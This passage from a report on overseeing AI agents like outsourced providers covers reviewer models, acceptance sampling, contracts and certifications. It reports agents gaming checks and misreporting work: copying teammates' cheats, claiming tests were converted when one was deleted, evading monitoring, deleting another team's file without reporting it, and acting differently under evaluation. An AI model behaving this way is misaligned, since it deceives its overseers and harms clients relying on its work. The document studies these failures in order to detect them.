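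Asking the same model three times and taking a majority vote brought no measurable gain. Voting helps when reviewers make different mistakes, but three runs of one model tend to miss the same things. An agent that rechecks its own work also tends to miss what it missed the first time.

The fixed rules caught every fault of four kinds and none of the other two kinds. Mohammadi later wrote a rule requiring the steps in a set order, which caught all 50 faults of one kind the fixed rules had missed. It also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the other rules had passed. Rules are easy to apply and reliable for a requirement that always holds, such as opening the delivery record before approval, but a rule about the exact order of steps can raise many alarms about deviations that may be harmless.

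False alarms matter because a person has to deal with them. If 5% of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices contained such faults, the reviewer that read only the reply would flag about 3,400, of which only about 300 would be faulty. At five minutes each, people would spend more than 280 hours checking the flags and still miss nearly 200 faults. Someone who finds that ten out of eleven flags are false will probably start dismissing them quickly. Even the step-by-step reviewer could be a burden. It raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half its flags would be wrong.

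An update to the program that ran the model also changed the reviewer's behaviour. With the same model and instructions, the reply-only reviewer flagged 20% to 26% of the faults that left the reply unchanged after the update. If the manufacturer had been charting the flags, the agent would have appeared to improve even though it hadn't changed. A reviewer therefore needs a new baseline after an update, just as the agent does.

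These models were small and older, and a current one would probably check replies better. The faults were also simpler than many that agents make, since each came from a single change. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other weaknesses to test for when models compare two agent records, including preferring the longer record and missing wrong data in a tool call.

### Problems that a reviewer noticed and nobody acted on

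Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated review of a commercial agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The conversations came from a test program, not from customers. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and tool calls and compared their findings with those of the automated review. In one batch, the automated review had caught two of nine recurring problems. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, it passed all of them, while the human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

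Many of the missed problems spanned several turns. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. An invoice agent could fail in the same way if it read that a supplier was in dispute and approved the payment ten steps later, even though each step might look fine by itself.

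In a set of 220 conversations, the reviewing model wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order, but the scoring form had no category for such problems, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the notes caused a conversation to fail, because the automatic check ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and don't establish how many described real defects, so many may have been false alarms.

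Human reviewers make mistakes too. In a third batch, the first round of review raised 147 suspected problems. A second round, which tried to refute each one, confirmed 85 and rejected 22 outright. Zhang and colleagues recommend automatic review as a minimum safeguard alongside human reading, which is sensible if the operator can read enough.

The manufacturer could run fixed rules on every log, have a different model check each step, and have people examine the flagged invoices and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, it would never learn what the rules and the model had both missed. It could also plant known faults in copies of correct logs, as Mohammadi did, and compare how often the reviewer flags the altered and original versions. This form of secondary monitoring would show that a reviewer had stopped working before a real error revealed it, but it can only test for the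 kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

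## Acceptance testing

Monitoring can catch problems while work is under way, but the client still has to decide whether to accept what the provider delivers, and payment usually depends on that decision.

### From agreed criteria to warranty

To reject bad work, a client has to agree with the provider beforehand on what counts as bad. Acceptance criteria turn the specification into tests with a definite result. "Check invoices accurately" is harder to test than "decide at least 495 of 500 past invoices correctly and approve none with altered bank details." If the two sides wait until delivery to agree on these criteria, the client may ask for more than it ordered, and the provider may dismiss every fault as a new requirement.

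Suppose the manufacturer commissions a program that reads paper invoices. After the provider tests it, the manufacturer's clerks try it in a user acceptance test. They use real invoices and awkward cases such as a credit note or a torn delivery slip, and rate the severity of each fault they find. The program can go into service if it sometimes prints a page crookedly, but not if it drops the last digit of an amount. The provider fixes the faults, and the clerks retest the program, including the parts that worked before. Contracts usually limit how long the client has to object, and many treat silence as acceptance.

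After acceptance, there is often a warranty period in which the provider repairs faults without charge. Some faults appear only in use, and some of those appear only after the warranty ends. If the program mishandles year-end invoices, for example, the fault won't show up in a May test or during a 90-day warranty that ends in August.

For a recurring service, the manufacturer judges each month's batch by a sample, and a provider whose batch fails typically has to redo it at its own expense. The sample can only reveal departures from the criteria. The maintainers' reviews of agents' code showed that work can pass every test and still be unacceptable.

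### The chance that a bad batch passes

In acceptance sampling, the two sides set a rule in advance: the client checks n randomly chosen items and accepts the batch if at most c are faulty. If a share p of a large batch is faulty, the chance that it passes is:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to k = c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and each term is the chance of finding exactly k faulty items. Suppose the client checks 80 invoices and accepts the batch if no more than two are faulty. If 1% of the batch is faulty, the chances of finding none, one and two are about 45%, 36% and 14%, so the batch passes 95% of the time. If 5% is faulty, those chances are about 2%, 7% and 14%, so the batch passes 23% of the time.

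| Faulty share of the batch | Chance that it passes | Average faulty share the client receives, if the provider corrects every rejected batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| 2% | 78% | 1.57% |
| 3% | 57% | 1.70% |
| 5% | 23% | 1.15% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.11% |

This plan is too weak for the manufacturer, whose SLA permits five wrong approvals per thousand. A batch with four times that error rate would pass 78% of the time. A larger sample would distinguish good batches from bad ones more reliably.

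The last column is the product of the other two. It peaks at about 1.7%, because very bad batches nearly always fail and the provider then corrects them. This gives the client some protection even if it doesn't know the provider's error rate, but the protection depends on the rework being correct. A human provider can give a rejected batch to its most careful clerks. An agent's operator needs to give the batch to a person or a different system, because the same agent would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

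### How many clean checks are enough

Before it lets a new provider or agent start, the client may want to know how high the error rate could be. Suppose it checks n items and finds no fault. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the client needs this chance to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the client needs 59 checks without a fault. It needs 299 for 1% and 598 for the manufacturer's limit of 0.5%. Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the same numbers. At five minutes per invoice, these checks take about 5, 25 and 50 hours. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

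Requiring a perfect sample often fails good providers. A provider with a 1% error rate would fail the 59-check test 45% of the time. If the client allows one fault, it needs 93 checks to rule out a 5% error rate, but the same provider would then fail only 24% of the time.

The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt. An agent with a 5% error rate has nearly a one in 20 chance of getting through 59 checks without a fault. If an operator tests 20 versions with that error rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A human provider rarely gets 20 attempts, but an operator can reword an agent's instructions 20 times in an afternoon. The operator should therefore test the chosen version once more, on invoices that were not used to choose it.

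### Errors that come in groups

These formulas treat each check as independent of the others, but copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of items checked, and m is the number in each group of similar items, such as invoices with the same layout. The correlation r measures how strongly items in a group tend to succeed or fail together. It is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if the items in each group are either all right or all wrong.

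Suppose the manufacturer checks 299 invoices, about ten from each supplier, and finds no errors. Let r be the correlation between errors on invoices from the same supplier. If r is 0.05, as it might be for clerks who make scattered mistakes, the sample is equivalent to about 206 independent checks and rules out error rates above roughly 1.4%. If r is 0.5 for an agent, the sample is equivalent to only about 54 independent checks and rules out error rates above about 5.4%. Both values of r are invented, and an operator would have to estimate its own from past errors.

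If the manufacturer draws its sample at random from all of last month's invoices, the binomial formula remains a good guide to that month's error rate, even if the errors all come from one supplier. Grouping does matter when the manufacturer checks a convenient block, such as Monday's invoices, or uses last month's result to predict how the agent will do next month. For a prediction, 299 invoices from 30 suppliers are mainly evidence about 30 layouts. The manufacturer would learn more by checking one invoice from each of 299 suppliers, although a misunderstood currency rule could still affect many of them at once.

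Reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

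Rejecting the work offered only limited protection, since 34% of the agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An operator that rejects a batch should therefore remove the faulty work from any record its agents share and give the rework to agents that never saw it.

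### Rare errors with large consequences

Counting faults gives a wrong cost code the same weight as a €200,000 payment to a forger. If one of a month's 10,000 invoices is such a forgery, a random sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. The manufacturer would need to check 9,500 invoices to have a 95% chance.

A small sample can miss even fairly common errors. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe misreporting of success, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted a failing one. If 2% of a client's sessions had such a fault, a random sample of 80 would contain none about one time in five.

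Most reported failures do much less damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people choose which incidents to post, so these figures can't show how often agents fail. They suggest that a simple count of faults would consist mostly of small ones.

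Factory inspectors have long dealt with this by grading defects as critical, major or minor and setting a separate limit for each. The manufacturer could check every payment above €10,000 and every change of bank details, and sample the rest. If 2% of invoices fell into the high-risk group, checking them all would take about 17 hours a month. This works equally well for agents and people, provided the client identifies risky invoices using the amounts and bank details in its payment system and doesn't rely on the agent to flag them. A forged invoice for €900 would still be among those only sampled, so the client would probably miss it.

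### Agents that aim at the test

Agreeing on acceptance criteria beforehand is fair to a provider, but the provider then knows what to aim at, as the bogus emergency calls in Lincolnshire showed. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

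According to Faisal, the tracker counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A client that checked only the free space would have accepted the work.

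Small differences between models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of about 4% could also mean that a model cheats every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so a client can look for an environment like its own work, but none of these rates predicts how often a model will cheat when handling invoices. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

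Cheating rates from different sources may not be comparable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Deleting another team's file might not qualify if nobody had forbidden it. The institute used a language model to find cases and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the model may have missed some.

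### Whether a client would accept the whole job

An agent that rarely cheats can still do poor work. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork and include animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

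In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. *RLI* reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators.

| Agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
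| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but better models may not explain the whole increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new setup for the last three agents in the table, in which a separate critic agent reviews the work and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The percentages correspond to 38 projects for Fable 5, 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. Models released since then would probably score higher.

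The standard differs from a real client's in some ways. A client might accept slightly worse work for a quarter of the price, and would normally ask for changes before rejecting anything. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and much of it is design work, so it provides little evidence about work on invoices. Among the failed projects in the early results, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. A simple program could reject many of these before a person looked at them.

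Partial credit can make agents look closer to acceptable than they are. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the successors of those two, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A client can seldom use work that is only two-thirds right, and finding the errors may take a long time.

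### Succeeding every time

An acceptance test usually tries each case once, but a language model can give different answers to the same case, so a single success may be luck. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, introduced a measure called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in s of n trials, the estimate for that task is:

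pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

For each task, pass^k is the share of possible sets of k trials that contain only successes, and the benchmark averages this share over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials of a task has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 54% and a pass^4 of 21% on that task.

Two agents with the same average can have very different results:

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
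|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: succeeds 90% of the time at every task | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| Consistent: always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On 10,000 invoices, the erratic agent and the consistent agent would each make about 1,000 mistakes, but the operator would need different remedies. If it ran the erratic agent three times on each invoice and took the majority decision, the success rate would rise from 90% to 97%. Voting would not help the consistent agent, but its mistakes may be easier to handle. If they all involve credit notes, the operator can send credit notes to a person.

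The erratic agent would score 99.9% on the measure Pu and colleagues used, which requires at least one success in three attempts. That score is useful to a client only if the client can tell which attempt was right. A client that pays an invoice whenever any of the three attempts approves it will pay more bad invoices.

### Hidden checks, separate testers and trial periods

Clients have long kept some test cases secret so that a provider can't prepare for them. This still makes sense with agents, as long as the criteria are public. The manufacturer can tell the operator that approvals must match the delivery record without revealing which 500 old invoices it will use to test this. Once the operator has seen the results, the manufacturer needs new cases, because someone may adjust the agent to fit the old ones.

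Hidden tests are less useful for finding out why an agent failed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files. Hidden tests did very little to improve the detection of cheating, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. An agent can fail a hidden test by cheating or by making an honest mistake. Either is a reason to reject the batch, but the operator needs to know which it was before deciding whether to correct the agent or replace it.

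Another hidden check is to plant a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added ways to cheat to a set of computer tasks, so that a program could detect when an agent used one without a person's or a model's judgment. The manufacturer could leave a file in the test folder that appears to contain the correct decisions and check whether the agent opens it. This shows only whether the agent takes that particular shortcut.

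Outsourcing clients also prefer that someone other than the maker test the work. With agents, using a different model as the tester may not be enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its acceptance rate for older agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it could help an operator compare two versions. But a client that relied on it for acceptance testing would have accepted many projects that people rejected.

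One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client had asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which normally come from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model along with an attractive picture from an image generator. To notice the mismatch, a tester has to open the 3D file in the right program and compare the model with the picture, and agents are still weak at using such programs. A judge based on similar technology tends to share the agent's weaknesses.

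The critic agent in the index's new setup improved the results, but an operator shouldn't use the same critic to decide whether to accept the work. The worker revises until the critic approves or the money runs out, so it has already fitted the final version to whatever the critic can detect. A tester that the worker hasn't been able to revise against should make the final decision, and for expensive or irreversible work that tester should probably be a person.

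Even small weaknesses in the tester affect whether a batch passes. If the manufacturer's checker misses one error in five, a batch with 5% errors looks like one with 4%, and its chance of passing the 80-invoice test rises from 23% to 37%. The operator can measure the checker's miss rate by slipping invoices with known errors into the sample.

A trial period is easier to arrange with an agent than with a provider. For the first month, the agent can decide on every invoice while the clerks still make the real decisions, and the manufacturer can compare their decisions. The manufacturer can then let the agent approve small invoices on its own and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. Some models behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, so the trial should look as much like ordinary work as possible. Each new version of the agent needs its own trial, which can include stored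 invoices. In May, for example, the operator can run it on last December's invoices and find the year-end fault that a human provider's warranty would have missed.

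## Contracts, audits and certificates

Rejecting a bad batch has little effect unless the provider loses something by it. Contracts set out some of these losses. A client can also consult outside examiners' findings, which is cheaper than doing its own examination of the provider.

### What a provider stands to lose

An SLA usually reduces the fee when the provider misses a target. Suppose the manufacturer pays €10,000 a month and deducts 10% for any month with too many wrong approvals. If the provider saves €3,000 a month by letting its clerks skip the delivery records, it comes out €2,000 ahead even if the manufacturer catches it every month. Cutting corners stops paying only when:

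chance of being caught × loss if caught > saving from cutting corners

Losing the contract usually costs a provider more than any deduction. If the provider in this invented example expects another €80,000 in profit from the manufacturer, a 5% monthly chance of losing the contract costs it €4,000 a month on average, which is more than it saves. Other clients may also hear why it lost the work. A client can make its threat to leave more credible by committing in stages, giving part of the work to a second provider or keeping the right to leave early. The threat weakens once nobody at the manufacturer can check invoices, because the provider knows the manufacturer can't easily leave.

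The form of payment also affects the provider's incentives. Under a fixed price, the provider keeps whatever it saves, which encourages it to work efficiently but also to skip checks. Under hourly payment, it has less reason to hurry, and the client may pay for both a mistake and its correction. Neither arrangement rewards accuracy unless the contract adds a separate incentive for it.

The provider may also owe damages, but contracts usually cap them, often at around a year's fees. With a cap of €120,000, the manufacturer would bear €80,000 of a €200,000 payment to a forger even if the provider was entirely at fault.

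### Incentives in offshore contracts

Liu and Aron (2015), in *Organizational Control, Incentive Contracts, and Knowledge Transfer in Offshore Business Process Outsourcing*, examined 139 offshore processes and a second dataset with 36 observations on each of 21 processes. Output was generally better when the contract tied incentives to quality. It was also better when people could describe the process fully in written instructions, and when client and provider shared an information system for it.

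In many of these arrangements, managers from both the client and the provider supervised the provider's staff. Whether the two sets of managers reinforced each other or duplicated each other's work depended on how fully the process could be written down, so adding a client manager may help some processes more than others.

An online appendix to the study, *A Note on Instrumental Variables*, suggests that one way incentives work is by leading providers to check more of their work. Each contract required the provider to check a set share of the work, and providers with larger penalties or rewards at stake exceeded that share by more, with a correlation of 0.63 for work in progress and 0.50 for finished work. By contrast, the provider in Aron and Singh's banking example checked less than its contract required once the bank stopped watching. The appendix takes its checking rates from quality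 records that the providers apparently kept themselves, and a provider facing a large penalty also has a reason to record more checks than it made.

The appendix also argues that incentives caused the better quality, using the extra checking as an instrumental variable. Such a variable should be related to the incentive but affect quality only through it. The second condition looks doubtful here, because extra checks would catch errors whatever prompted them.

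Another study, *Overcoming cross-organizational barriers to success in offshore projects* (2021), covers 270 project teams that a leading Indian software company and several of its US clients managed over three years. Projects had more trouble when the two organisations worked in different ways. The terms of the SLA affected results through the teams' "transition processes", which in research on teams usually means taking stock, setting goals and planning between periods of work, not handing over a service. An SLA seems to change results partly by changing what a team plans for, including how it balances the client's needs against its own costs. If the SLA leads a team to plan around the wrong target, the team will probably do the wrong work, even if it does that work well.

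### What contracts leave out

A contract can create incentives only for what it mentions. Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one: they don't foresee every situation, describing those they do foresee takes time, and some facts can't be proved to a court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

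Some gaps in a contract are deliberate. Two companies may expect to know more in a year and plan to renegotiate then, or leave a question for a court to settle if it comes up. Someone still has to decide what happens in the meantime. One result in the theory is that the right to decide should go to the side whose unwritten decisions matter most to the joint outcome. For the invoices, that might mean letting the provider decide how to train and supervise its clerks, while the manufacturer decides what to do about a supplier in dispute.

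Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI with an example from earlier safety research. A robot has learned to move boxes across an empty room. Someone then puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. The worker knows that breaking it would be wrong and might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and people fill them in from law and custom.

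Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a longer list of rules wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the vase doesn't matter. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms around them, as people do.

Their paper describes systems that learned from a single reward. Agents based on language models have since learned a lot about human norms from text, and most would presumably recognise that breaking a vase is bad, but they don't always act on this knowledge. In Gray Swan's test, an agent deleted another team's file to free storage space, much as the robot broke the vase. The AM-Bench agents that broke unstated constraints had a different problem, because they couldn't work out one company's rules from general knowledge of norms. A new clerk wouldn't know those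 rules either, but would have a reason to ask, since a serious mistake might get them fired.

### Whether a penalty reaches the agent

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) compares introducing an agent to taking on a new employee, but adds that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and reputational incentives. If the manufacturer fines the company that operates an agent, the company loses money and may add checks, rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. The agent itself loses nothing, so the fine works only if someone at the company finds out what went wrong and fixes it. A provider with human staff also has to pass the pressure on to them, but a clerk may become more careful without anyone redesigning the job.

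Training is the nearest thing to an incentive for the agent. Developers reward some behaviour during training, which makes it more likely later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the reward differs from what people want, the agent may pursue the reward to their detriment, much as a provider pursues its margin. But the model's developer sets that reward, and the manufacturer has no say in it. An operator could write in the instructions that every wrong approval costs €50. This might make the agent more careful, but the agent would lose nothing when it made a mistake. The agents in Vaid's experiments did react to whether reviewers had accepted a teammate's cheating, though this looks more like following an example than fearing a penalty.

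Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider using an agent's requests for help as evidence about its aims. An agent loses more from being corrected if its aims differ from the human's, so a willingness to ask might suggest that their aims match. But they note that an agent could ask only about decisions where it expects agreement.

Even the company behind the agent may bear less of the loss than the client expects. Mottau and McNamara warn that providers often try to pass on their AI supplier's terms, which may undercut what the client negotiated. A provider could promise accurate invoice decisions but, through an attached licence, accept no responsibility for the model's output. The two lawyers advise clients to make the SLA define who is responsible for an agent's errors, and to require a record of which decisions agents made and on what criteria.

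A manufacturer that runs the agent itself has no provider to fine, but it may be able to buy insurance. According to the audit firm LRQA, the voice AI company ElevenLabs has announced an insurance policy for AI voice agents, and the policy depended on a certificate. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine the agent first and charge more for a bad one.

### Appraisals, ISO certificates and SOC reports

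Few clients can inspect a provider thoroughly before signing a contract, so they often rely on someone else's inspection. These inspections have similar names but provide different evidence.

KPMG's *CMMI for Services (CMMI-SVC)* (2016) describes the three classes of the CMMI appraisal method in use a decade ago. Class C could be used to review the written processes, and class B to check whether projects followed them. Only class A led to a rating. A provider could therefore truthfully say it had been through a CMMI appraisal without having a CMMI level.

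An ISO certificate confirms that an organisation's management system meets an ISO standard. ISO writes the standard, and a separate certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate.

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) report contains an accountant's opinion on a provider's controls, the measures it uses to prevent or catch errors. SOC 1 covers controls that affect clients' financial accounts, so it would suit invoice checking, while SOC 2 covers security and related matters such as confidentiality. Both come in two types. For a type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

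Suppose the provider's software blocks every approval until the clerk has opened the delivery record. If the provider switched the block on in June, it could get a good type 1 report dated 30 June. For a type 2 report on January to June, the auditor might test 25 approvals from different weeks and list any that went through without the clerk opening the record. The type 2 report is much better evidence of how the provider normally works.

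Agents complicate the type 2 report because the model can change during the period it covers. If the operator replaced the model at the start of March and again at the start of June, about four of the 25 approvals would come from the model now in use. This matters little for the software block, which works the same way with any model, but a great deal for a control that depends on the model's judgment, such as an instruction to send suspicious invoices to a person.

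### Satyam's ratings and its accounts

In March 2006, the Indian company Satyam Computer Services announced that it had reached CMMI level 5 after ten assessments in 30 months, covering 16 business units that delivered IT services, according to Oneindia's *Satyam bags SEI CMMI Level 5* (2006). In January 2009, its chairman admitted that he had inflated its profits for years.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that senior managers created more than 6,000 false invoices and that employees forged bank statements to show that customers had paid them. Satyam's books listed over $1 billion in cash and similar assets that did not exist, which made up half of the company's total assets. According to GMT Research, a firm that looks for accounting irregularities, the fraud ran from April 1999 to September 2008, so it was under way throughout the assessments. By the end, Satyam was overstating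 its revenue by 22% and its operating profit by 91%. A court convicted the chairman and nine others in 2015.

The fraud does not show that the ratings were wrong, and Satyam's programmers may well have worked as carefully as the ratings implied. The assessors had examined how teams delivered software and services. For example, Business Standard's *Satyam overseas projects assessed at CMMI level 5* reports that a private assessment firm appraised the company's projects in Melbourne. Such an appraisal would not involve confirming balances with a bank in India, which was the job of Satyam's financial auditors.

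A client that took level 5 as a sign of a sound company would still have made a serious mistake, because a provider without the money it claims to have may be unable to finish the work or pay damages. Satyam is a good example of why US bank regulators list a provider's finances and its controls as separate things to examine.

Satyam's connection with the eSourcing model raises a different concern. Satyam was a founding partner of the Carnegie Mellon centre that developed the model, and it paid for the work, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Carnegie Mellon Creates Rating System for IT-Outsourcing Service Providers* (2002). It was also to be the first company authorised to use the method to appraise other providers. Domain-b's *Satyam enables first ever eSCM certification in the world* (2003) reports that Satyam helped a unit of the Korean company LG CNS obtain the first eSourcing certificate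 in 2003. Satyam's outsourcing subsidiary, Nipuna, later became the first company to reach level 5.

From 2004, the testing company Underwriters Laboratories evaluated applicants and Carnegie Mellon issued the certificates, according to Raghavendra's *Carnegie Mellon standard for ITeS*. Nothing suggests that Nipuna's rating was undeserved. But the university was rating part of Satyam, which had funded the model, and a client reading the certificate would not necessarily have known about the funding.

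The Korean certificate also shows how easily people can misread a rating's scope. It covered LGNet, a unit that provided network connections, but the announcement also described it as an award to LG CNS. Clients of other parts of LG CNS would have learned nothing from the certificate about the people doing their work.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. To be certified, an organisation must show an outside certification body that it has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures for its AI systems. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in the first two, according to StartISO's training course *Maintaining Compliance*. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies. The standards seller iTeh summarises it as covering auditors' competence, special audits, and the suspension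 and withdrawal of certificates.

The certificate doesn't depend on any particular model, so if the manufacturer switches its invoice agent to a new one, the certificate remains valid as long as the manufacturer manages the switch properly. This is reasonable for a management standard, but it limits what a client can conclude from the certificate. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that a UL certificate does not guarantee continued conformity, or the performance or results of any AI system.

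### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Capgemini proposed the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written authorisation for each use of an agent. It records what the agent may do in one workflow, which actions need approval, how software enforces these limits, what tests the agent has passed and who is responsible.

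For the invoices, the profile might let the agent read orders and delivery records and approve payments up to €10,000. It would require a person to approve larger payments and forbid any change to bank details. If the manufacturer also used the agent to answer suppliers' emails, the agent would need a second profile. When one agent passes work to another, the second may do only what both have permission to do, so the invoice agent could not get a supplier's bank details changed by passing the request to an agent with wider permissions.

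The organisation examines itself, with no outside assessor named in the process. The deployment's owner and a separate risk owner both sign the authorisation and review it on a schedule they set. They also review it after an incident, when performance drifts, or when the agent's tools, authority or setting change. A new model doesn't automatically cancel the authorisation, but someone has to assess whether it affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or tests, and a person must review the update before it takes effect. In practice, a new model should usually need new tests, because the profile ties test results to a specific configuration.

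The World Economic Forum recognises that human approval can become a formality, because people who approve hundreds of actions get tired and start to trust the agent's recommendations. The Forum suggests rotating approvers and testing them on cases with known answers. But an internal profile gives outsiders little assurance, because the company that wants to use the agent also decides whether the agent is ready.

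### Certificates for particular agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, assessed by outside examiners, that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess against it, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole organisation, whereas AIUC-1 covers a specific agent in use.

According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, accredited auditors assess the operator's controls. AIUC itself runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The standard requires outside tests at least every three months for harmful or made-up output, actions beyond the agent's scope and unauthorised use of tools. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a vendor of customer service agents.

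For the manufacturer, a tester might try to trick the agent into paying an unapproved supplier or reading another company's records. Such tests are useful, but the standard sets no maximum error rate for the job itself. An agent could pass every test and still approve too many invoices with the wrong quantity.

AIUC also has several interests in the outcome. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The operator chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that claims on certified agents would cost their own insurance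 business money. That gives the company an incentive to be careful, provided it insures enough of the agents it certifies. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create false confidence.

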